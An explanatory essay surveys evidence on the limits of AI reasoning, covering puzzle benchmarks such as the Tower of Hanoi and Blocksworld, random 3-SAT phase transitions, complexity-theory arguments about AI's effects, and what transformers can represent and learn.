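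Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. A chain of thought helped on medium-sized puzzles, made little difference or lowered accuracy on the smallest, and did not prevent failure on the largest. The models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although most of their token budget was unused.

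Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of required moves rose, but the number of moves did not predict which puzzles the models would find harder. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that needed around 100 moves, yet consistently failed at river crossings that needed around 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11, and could go wrong as early as the fourth crossing.

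Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The models had probably learned this famous algorithm in training, so the prompt may have added little to what they knew. Even so, the result is evidence against the vocabulary theory, because an eight-disk tower has a very short description for a solver that has the algorithm, and the models failed anyway.

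A second test with Checker Jumping had the same outcome but is weaker evidence. The algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves one after another and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to do a lot of searching.

### Output limits and answers in code

The paper's title and its talk of "collapse" prompted a quick reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, in which Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. He argued, among other things, that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the moves for 12 disks but not for 13.

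Lawsen was right about the tallest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those with more than 12 disks. But the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggested that the models were choosing to abbreviate. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Abbreviation can't be the whole explanation, though, because with eight disks the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40.

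Two later experiments support Shojaee and colleagues on this point. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and no answer reached the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies that took turns and discussed the puzzle did even worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

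Random errors in choosing tokens don't explain the collapse either. Language models normally pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with randomness on.

In one experiment, Lawsen changed the form of the answer by asking several models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues responded that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about a model's ability to reason.

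Writing a program to solve the puzzle and listing the moves by hand are different tasks, and a model can be good at writing the program but bad at listing the moves. The ability to write the program is usually more relevant to forecasting what AI will be able to do, because anyone who needs 32,767 correct moves will let the model run code. But success with such a famous puzzle is weak evidence that a model could devise a method for an unfamiliar one.

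### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. They later removed the puzzles and pointed out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

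Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, running each ten times. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs. Its worst results came with five pairs and a three-person boat.

With four seats in the boat, two pairs row across, one pair rows back to fetch another, and so on until everyone is over. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, all following this same pattern. With three seats, two pairs can't travel together, so the solver has to split pairs up and check who is left with whom. Five pairs need only 11 crossings with three seats, but this puzzle was much harder for the model than the 100-pair puzzle with four.

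In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) looked for the structural features behind such differences. They trained two small language models, with 60 million and 124 million parameters, on the same four kinds of puzzle at sizes 1 to 7. The better model solved 97.3% of new Blocks World puzzles at those sizes and 81.0% at sizes 8 to 10. Neither model solved any river-crossing puzzles, although these had shorter solutions at sizes 1 to 7, averaging 3.5 moves compared with 5.9 for Blocks World.

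Mannem and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call locality. A solver can check whether a block can move by looking only at the top of its stack, but it has to consider everyone on both banks to check whether a boatload is safe. This explanation is plausible, but Blocks World also has fewer options at each step, and an experiment with only four puzzles can't separate the two effects. The models were also tiny, so the result is a better guide to which structures are hard to learn from examples than to what leading systems can do.

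### Later models and larger towers

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with nine puzzles, including Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube, and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that differed from puzzle to puzzle. Newer models had replaced GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by late 2026, so the study doesn't show where the limits are now.

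On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy can drop sharply even when a solver follows the algorithm. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant chance of error on each move would make accuracy plunge within a few disks. The sharp drops on this puzzle therefore don't establish that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. Utsho and colleagues interpret them that way because they expect a solver that really followed an algorithm to get worse gradually. Their threshold doesn't distinguish sharp drops from gradual ones, because it is the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gentle decline has a steepest point.

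A different set-up can overcome the collapse without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that queries a language model separately for each move. It samples several answers, discards any with warning signs such as faulty formatting, and accepts a move once it is a set number of votes ahead of every alternative. MAKER completed a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves without a mistake, using relatively small models with no long chain of thought.

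The million-move Tower of Hanoi has the same structure whether one model attempts it in a single answer or MAKER solves it move by move, but it is much less difficult for MAKER, which succeeds where the single model would almost certainly fail. MAKER's designers helped by deciding in advance what would count as a step, which is easy for a puzzle with fixed rules and much harder for a task such as writing a business plan.

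### The same puzzle in different words

The puzzle studies so far varied a puzzle's structure and measured how its difficulty changed. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) instead holds the structure fixed and changes only the words. It uses planning domains, which are formal descriptions of small worlds. A domain lists predicates, such as "block a is clear", and actions, each with the facts it requires and the facts it changes.

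They first asked whether anyone can estimate a puzzle's structural complexity without solving it. They generated 200 instances in each of seven domains and looked for the shortest plan with breadth-first search, which tries all one-move plans, then all two-move plans, and so on. They excluded instances that exceeded a fixed search budget and tested how well various quick estimates ranked the rest by plan length.

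The best estimate came from a classical planning heuristic called h_add. It assumes that actions never undo anything, so once a block is clear, it stays clear. Under that assumption, it counts the rounds of actions needed for each missing part of the goal to first appear, then adds up the counts.

| Estimate of plan length | Mean rank correlation with the shortest plan |
|---|---|
| h_add | 0.931 |
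| A language model shown 20 solved examples | 0.826 |
| Number of goals | 0.802 |
| Number of objects | 0.657 |
| A neural network designed for the purpose | 0.400 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimate put every instance in the right order, and 0 means no relation. The figures are averages over three domains that the trained methods had not seen. So at least for short plans in worlds with fully explicit rules, estimating plan length in advance is close to a solved problem. The search budget probably excluded many of the hardest instances, including 37% of those in Blocksworld (the same kind of puzzle as Blocks World), and the estimates may be less accurate for the excluded instances.

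Debnath and colleagues then measured how often Qwen 2.5-72B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could produce a valid plan. The model was far behind the leading systems of 2026. It attempted 40 small Blocksworld instances from a pool in which each instance had two to eight blocks and a shortest plan of at most 10 moves. It then attempted the same 40 with a growing share of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones. A simulator checked every plan.

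| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

Renaming doesn't change the shortest plan, the branching or the dependencies. The model still made more mistakes, such as malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point in the plan, though it never refused to answer. Because the structure was identical, no measure of it could have predicted the extra mistakes.

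The vocabulary theory correctly predicts that the renamed puzzles will be harder, because familiar words such as "stack" no longer help. But it seems to predict only a small increase in difficulty. The prompt contained the full rules of the renamed domain, and a solver that already knows Blocksworld needs only a short glossary to translate them. The glossary is the same length for a ten-move plan as for a two-move one.

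With only 40 instances, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 52.0% to 79.9% for the original names and 26.3% to 55.4% for the fully renamed version. In a separate test in the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30.0% of ordinary Blocksworld instances and 35.0% of instances with obscure names. The two groups contained different puzzles, so this doesn't contradict the main experiment. But the model solved 67.5% of ordinary Blocksworld instances in the main experiment and only 30.0% in this test, which suggests that the choice of instances can matter as much as the names.

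The separate test included three smaller models. With obscure names, Qwen 2.5-14B's score fell from 40.0% to 0% and Gemma2-9B's from 40.0% to 27.5%, while Mistral-7B solved nothing in either version. All four models scored 0% in a domain about delivering packages by truck. Its shortest plans were only slightly longer than Blocksworld's, with a median of five moves compared with four among the instances that breadth-first search solved. None of these was a leading model, and stronger ones may do much better with obscure names.

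### When more structure does mean more failure

Structural complexity still matters. When researchers add parts but keep the wording and question type the same, success usually falls. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, show this with the Personal Relation Task. The solver reads a list of who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child in a group of six people, then has to interpret a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend". The phrases contained two to five relations.

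Five language models answered 1,280 questions each. Their average accuracy was 93.0% with two relations, 88.2% with three, 86.0% with four and 82.4% with five. This is close to what we would expect if the models had about a 4% chance of getting each relation wrong. Accuracy fell more for some models than for others, from 98.1% to 92.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 88.4% to 68.8% for Llama 3.3.

Evelo and colleagues also replaced the English names and relations with arbitrary letters. This lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 79.7%, a larger drop than adding three relations caused. People's accuracy on phrases with two relations also fell, from 85.0% to 74.0%.

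People and models differed more in which kind of answer they found easier. Half of the questions asked which person a phrase referred to, and the other half asked for a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). People did better at naming the person, with 82.8% correct compared with 71.1% for the formula. The models did better on the formula, with 95.0% correct compared with 79.8% for naming the person, although both kinds of question used phrases with the same structure.

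## What computational complexity theory says about AI

Computational complexity, unlike structural complexity, describes how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this growth that hold for every possible program, including any AI system. Some writers conclude from these theorems that AI will run into mathematical limits before it can change the world much, but most of the theorems are too narrow to support that conclusion.

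### Growth rates, P and NP

On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm's running time depends heavily on how the number of steps grows with the input size, n.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n log₂ n | 0.03 millionths of a second | 0.3 millionths of a second | 0.7 millionths of a second |
| n² | 0.1 millionths of a second | 2.5 millionths of a second | 10 millionths of a second |
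| 2ⁿ | 1 millionth of a second | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than that of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The first two rows are polynomial and the last is exponential. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors, so they treat 5n² steps and 5,000n² steps as the same rate of growth.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any program can find one that quickly.

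The standard example is 3-SAT, which can be described as a host choosing which dishes to serve. Each guest makes three requests, such as "serve nachos" or "don't serve pie", and is happy if the host grants at least one. The problem is to decide whether any menu makes every guest happy. Formally, each dish is a variable and each guest's list of requests is a clause. The host can check a menu quickly by going down the guest list, but finding one that works may take far longer, because n dishes allow 2ⁿ menus.

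The host doesn't have to try them all. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 dishes, that cuts the 40 trillion years in the table to about 25,000 years.

3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, and nobody has found one or proved that none exists. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP are different at 96%. A small change to the problem can make it tractable. If each guest makes only two requests, a program can always find the answer in polynomial time.

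### What a hardness theorem covers

If P and NP are different, no program can solve every instance of 3-SAT exactly in polynomial time. This result is about how running time grows with the size of the instance, so it doesn't apply to any single instance. For any one instance, there is a program that simply prints the right answer, and the difficulty is finding that program. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the similar point that someone might solve a given instance by exploiting a regularity in it, or avoid having to solve it at all.

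The theorem also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size. If every guest's list includes "serve bread", the host can satisfy them all by serving bread, even with a million guests. Large instances from practical work are often easy for less obvious reasons. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a program that solved a planning problem by translating it into a satisfiability problem with 1.46 million variables and 141.5 million clauses.

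The average case is how long a typical instance takes, which depends on where the instances come from. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, takes about n² steps to sort n items in the worst case, but about n log n when the items are randomly ordered. Merge sort never takes more than about n log n steps, but Quicksort is usually faster in practice.

Accepting an approximate answer can help even more. The travelling-salesman problem, which is also NP-hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest tour for an instance with 85,900 cities, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest by 2007. They could establish this without knowing the shortest route because a separate calculation gives a lower bound on the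 length of any tour.

Good approximations aren't always available. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. For example, suppose a host wants to divide guests between two tables to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. This too is a worst-case result, so a particular party may be easy.

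Protein structure prediction shows why the instances of a problem that occur in nature may be easier than the worst cases. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard in simplified mathematical models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless accurately predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test in 2020. It learned from known structures and from comparisons between related proteins, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It also doesn't have to handle arbitrary chains, because evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, since a protein that took trillions of years to fold would be useless to a cell.

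### Where the hard instances are

Random 3-SAT instances show that the hard cases can be concentrated in a narrow range. Suppose there are n dishes and m guests, each with three random requests. A random menu disappoints a given guest only if it denies all three requests, which has a 1 in 8 chance. The average number of menus that make everyone happy is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

With 100 dishes, the average is about 3 × 10¹⁸ menus for 200 guests, 220,000 for 427 guests and 0.00002 for 600 guests. The average is misleading in the middle of this range because a few instances with a huge number of solutions pull it up. With about 4.27 guests per dish, a large random instance has a roughly even chance of having a solution. Nearly every large instance below that ratio has one, and almost none above it do. Physicists call a sudden change like this, such as water freezing, a phase transition.

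The hardest instances for standard solving programs lie close to the transition. With few guests, most sensible choices work out, and with very many, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the program can quickly establish that no menu works. Near 4.27, a program can make many choices before reaching a contradiction, and then it has to go back and try others.

Each extra guest adds a part to the problem and more dependencies between dishes, so structural complexity keeps rising, but difficulty rises and then falls.

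Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested whether language models show the same pattern. They generated about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables and up to 110 clauses. One version of the test presented the formulas as lists of numbers, and another presented them as menu puzzles like the one above. The models had to give a solution or state that there was none.

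GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were accurate when there were few or very many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region in between. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones. Its written reasoning resembled a real search in which it made guesses, found contradictions and went back to earlier choices, although it sometimes gave up early or overlooked a clause.

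High scores in the easy regions don't necessarily show good reasoning. A formula with very many clauses almost always has no solution, so a model could learn to answer "no solution" whenever the prompt is long. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions, but the other models were more accurate on formulas with many solutions, where a lucky guess is more likely.

NP-hardness does not explain the failures. Ten variables allow only 1,024 combinations, which a laptop can check in well under a second. The models also did worse near the corresponding transition in 2-SAT, the version with two requests per guest, even though 2-SAT is in P. R1 was still nearly perfect on 2-SAT. The failures therefore show how well early-2025 models could carry out a small search in their own text, and newer models have since replaced them. A model that can run code could pass the formula to a standard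 solver, which can handle thousands of variables.

### Does complexity put a limit on AI's effects?

The writer Ramez Naam used growth rates to argue that AI won't improve itself explosively. In his model, designing an intelligence of level N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a system only √2, or 1.41, times as capable as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Each generation would be weaker than the last. Gwern answers that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy its own code and get an equally capable system. Naam's model makes more sense as a claim about diminishing returns, in which each further gain in intelligence takes more effort than the one before.

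Gwern also reconstructs the general argument behind this and similar claims as a series of premises, each open to an objection.

1. *Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.* These classes describe exact solutions in the worst case, and most work requires neither. An agent can also change the task. A company whose warehouse robots can't find their way around as well as people can put barcodes on the floor.
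2. *An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.* The 85,900-city tour is a counterexample, since few delivery companies have that many stops.
3. *The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.* Gwern replies that better code, specialised chips and more computers can make one agent thousands of times faster than another. How much this helps depends on the growth rate. A thousand times more computation allows instances about 32 times as large if the work grows as n². If it grows as 2ⁿ, n can increase by only about 10, so the premise is right for tasks that really are exponential.
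4. *Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards.* In a competition, a small advantage can win the whole prize. A shipping company that cuts costs by 1% or 2% through better routes gains a great deal if its profit is only a few per cent of revenue.
5. *Slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences.* Small advantages can accumulate. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo should have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, Komodo would take a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.
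6. *If each AI system has only small effects, all of them together do too.* It takes 15 years or more to train a human Go champion, while anyone with the software and enough computers can run thousands of copies of a Go program.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and the first is the weakest. In Go, for example, deciding who wins from a given position is at least as hard as any problem in NP when the board can grow without limit. Yet AI systems play far better than people on the standard board, which they can do without playing perfectly.

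The same limits apply to people. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that if P and NP are different, this restricts human brains as well as computers. Because the limits apply equally to both, they can't be used to predict which will do better. To outperform people, an AI needs only better rules of thumb than theirs.

The failure of the argument from NP-hardness doesn't show that AI will improve explosively. Returns to AI research might still diminish quickly for other reasons, such as slow experiments, and finding out requires measurement. Complexity is also useful as a rough guide to which methods can handle large inputs. A method that takes about n log n steps probably can, but if the only known method takes 2ⁿ steps, it makes sense to look for another approach.

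### Where hardness remains a limit

Most ways around a hardness theorem rely on instances having helpful structure, or on a nearly right answer being good enough. Cryptographers design problems with neither. They pick keys at random from a collection in which they believe almost every instance is hard, so an attacker can't wait for an easy one. A key with one wrong digit is normally useless. A computer that tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try every 128-bit key.

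NP-hardness alone wouldn't provide this security, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy for nearly all random instances. The security of current systems rests on unproved assumptions about particular problems, and AI is now testing those assumptions. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), a post on the blog of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, lists an AI-discovered attack on lattice problems, the basis of some newer encryption. The attack needs a quantum computer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about further results too dangerous to publish. Aaronson expects some new algorithms to break systems now in use, though he doesn't know which ones (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

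An attacker may be able to read encrypted messages even if the cipher is unbreakable. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained data without solving any hard mathematical problem, including exploiting software bugs, tampering with hardware and stealing keys. A forecast that AI won't break a certain cipher is therefore much safer than a forecast that it won't read messages encrypted with it.

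Some physical systems are also impractical to predict exactly. Describing 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers in quantum mechanics, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and a quantum computer might solve some of these problems without listing all these numbers. Weather, by contrast, is hard to predict because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow exponentially. Each extra day of detailed forecast therefore requires much better measurements, however clever the forecaster is.

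### Is learning to be intelligent an intractable problem?

Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory to the problem of building AI rather than to the tasks AI would do. They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as they like of how people behave in different situations. The engineer wants a learning method that uses these examples to produce a program of limited size that behaves like a human. The program only has to do better than chance by more than a negligible amount.

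Their proof shows that a fast method for this could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. A fast way to do that would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

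The theorem applies even when very little accuracy is required, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid it. But it is still a worst-case result. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. In effect, the proof requires the learning method to cope with any distribution of situations and behaviour, including ones built to hide their pattern as a cipher does. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. For example, people usually stop at red lights, and sentences mostly follow a grammar.

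Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that a given learning system picks up most readily. A defender of the theorem could point out that nobody has specified what structure makes human behaviour learnable, but that doesn't show that learning it is impossible.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, because an argument like the one it targets would also rule out things engineers already do. Gwern lists training a neural network as NP-hard, in the sense that finding the best settings for arbitrary data is hard. Engineers train networks every day by accepting good settings, rather than the best ones, on data that has structure.

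### When the best-known time isn't the true one

The fastest known method for a problem may not be the fastest possible one, and experts have confused the two. According to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026), mathematicians believed for millennia that the multiplication method taught in school was the fastest, until a student found a faster one in 1960. The school method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers.

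The Fourier transform has a similar history. It converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. Doing this directly takes about n² operations, or a trillion for a million measurements. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n, or 20 million. For six decades nobody improved on this growth rate or proved in general that it was the best possible.

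On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated algorithms that beat n log n for both the Fourier transform and multiplication. Aaronson gives the new growth rate as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of 9s is approximate. Taken literally, this formula saves far less than one operation on a million measurements. The result was still a theoretical surprise, because mathematicians widely believed n log n to be optimal for multiplication, as Harvey (2026) notes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*.

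Seven weeks later, OpenAI found nearly the exact answer for the Fourier transform in a standard theoretical model called a linear circuit. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains how it works. The circuit starts from the measurements, and each of its gates computes a weighted sum of two numbers it already has. The cost is the number of gates. OpenAI proved two bounds:

- A lower bound: every such circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates.
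- An upper bound: for any ε above zero, however small, a constant times n(log n)^(½ + ε) gates are enough.

A running time is a property of the problem only if a lower bound proves that no method can be faster. Earlier proofs that n log n was necessary had added restrictions, such as a 1973 proof that allowed no weight larger than one. Without those restrictions, n log n turned out to be only the running time of the best method anyone had found.

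Experts have also underestimated how hard a problem is. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were confident that the time to multiply two n × n grids of numbers could grow almost as slowly as n². In November, OpenAI proved that the true exponent is 9/4.

Even 3-SAT turned out to be easier in theory than most computer scientists thought. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, and many hardness results assumed this hypothesis. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of its algorithm without human input. The algorithm's running time for n variables grows more slowly than cⁿ for any constant c above 1, such as 1.01. The algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

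None of this helps solve real 3-SAT problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Buterin calls such algorithms "galactic" because they are faster than other algorithms only on inputs larger than anyone will ever encounter, and he thinks most of the recent AI discoveries are of this kind.

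A forecaster should therefore allow that a best-known running time may be improved, and ask whether the improvement would matter at realistic input sizes. A proved lower bound is more informative, because it limits every future solver, however intelligent. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Leaving constant factors aside, even the best possible Fourier circuit would therefore need at most four or five times fewer gates than the 1965 method.

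## What neural networks can represent and learn

A neural network can fail at a task even when no lower bound rules out success. It may be unable to express a solution, meaning that no setting of its parameters would solve the task. Training may fail to find a solution that exists. Or the training data may contain too few examples of the task for the network to learn it. Each cause has a different remedy, so a forecaster needs to know which one applies.

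### A fixed number of rounds

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then processes the result. All positions do this at the same time. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, so it does 32 rounds of computation before producing a token, whether the prompt has ten words or a thousand.

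The class TC0 describes what a fixed number of rounds can achieve. It contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds if the number of gates grows only polynomially and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. One such problem is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. For four bits, the first round uses four gates:

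- Gate 1 is on if the string has at least one 1.
- Gate 2 is on if it has at least two.
- Gate 3 is on if it has at least three.
- Gate 4 is on if it has four.

In the second round, a single gate checks whether more odd-numbered gates (1 and 3) are on than even-numbered gates (2 and 4). The string 1011 turns on gates 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is odd. A million-bit string needs a million gates in the first round, but still only two rounds.

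Other tasks seem to need more rounds as they get longer. In a shell game with five cups, each swap acts on the result of the one before, and nobody knows a way to find the final arrangement in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. If some widely believed conjectures are true, it therefore cannot solve long shell games or decide whether a route exists between two places in a large network of one-way streets.

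A chain of thought gets round this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and each new token brings another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this helps for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and probably not the one-way streets |
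| About n | Any task that needs one reading of the input and a fixed number of internal states, including the shell game |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, while transformers with an unlimited chain can imitate any computer program.

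The theorems assume that the number of digits in the transformer's numbers grows only slightly as the text gets longer. The positive results also assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, which weights some positions equally and ignores the rest. The limits hold with or without these changes. Like the hardness theorems for 3-SAT, however, they concern growing inputs and don't rule out success at any one length.

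The table also assumes the best possible settings of the network, which training may never find. Although P includes many useful problems, a chain whose length grows as n³ would take far too much computation for a long document.

### Parity is easy to program but hard to learn

One line of Python computes the parity of a list of bits:

```
sum(bits) % 2
```

Parity is in TC0, so a transformer should be able to express it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts that researchers first proved that a simplified transformer, in which each position attends to only one other, cannot express parity. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary attention, which averages over many positions. Yet transformers trained on strings and their parities have great trouble learning the rule, especially for long strings.

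The usual training method is gradient descent. It measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each internal number, or parameter, would affect the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This works well when a partly right solution does better than a guess.

In the parity task, a network must decide whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, and it does no better than guessing if it ignores even one bit. Suppose it has learned to use the first three bits of a random four-bit string, and they are 101. If the fourth bit is 0, the string has two 1s and the answer is even. If it is 1, the answer is odd. The network is still right only half the time, and the same is true whichever three bits it uses. If the task is instead to decide whether at least three of the four bits are 1, the chance that the answer is yes is 1 in 8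 when the first bit is 0 and 1 in 2 when it is 1, so a network that uses only this bit has already learned something about the answer.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why some functions are hard for transformers through sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings.

| Task | Sensitivity, 4 bits | Sensitivity, 100 bits |
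|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Are more than half the bits 1? | 1.5 | About 8 |
| Parity | 4 | 100 |

Because attention takes averages, one bit in a string of 100 usually has only a small influence on what the network computes. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that influence enough to reverse the answer, which also magnifies any small error in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long inputs, tiny random changes to the parameters make a transformer that computes parity stop doing so correctly. The parameter settings that work therefore occupy a small region, and the loss around it is nearly flat, so gradient descent has difficulty finding them.

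In experiments with transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the dip in the loss around the solution for parity became narrower as the strings got longer. For the less sensitive tasks, the dip was far wider and changed little. Some of the networks did learn parity at these lengths, so the experiments show it getting harder to learn, not becoming impossible. The theorem covers encoders, which read the whole text in both directions, while most chatbots are decoders, which process each token using only the text up to that point. The theorem also describes where the solutions lie and doesn't prove what happens during training.

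*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that multiplication and finding the median are highly sensitive, like parity, although both are in TC0.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, define a task's globality as the smallest number of input tokens a network must combine, along with a count of how often each token occurs, to get some information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality stays constant as the input grows.

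This barrier applies to the parity of a subset of a string's bits, such as 50 particular bits out of 100. Any 49 of the 50 give no information about the parity, and the total number of 1s in the string hardly helps, so the globality is 50. The parity of three particular bits has a globality of only 3, and transformers learn such tasks well. The barrier doesn't explain why the parity of a whole string is hard, because the total number of 1s determines it.

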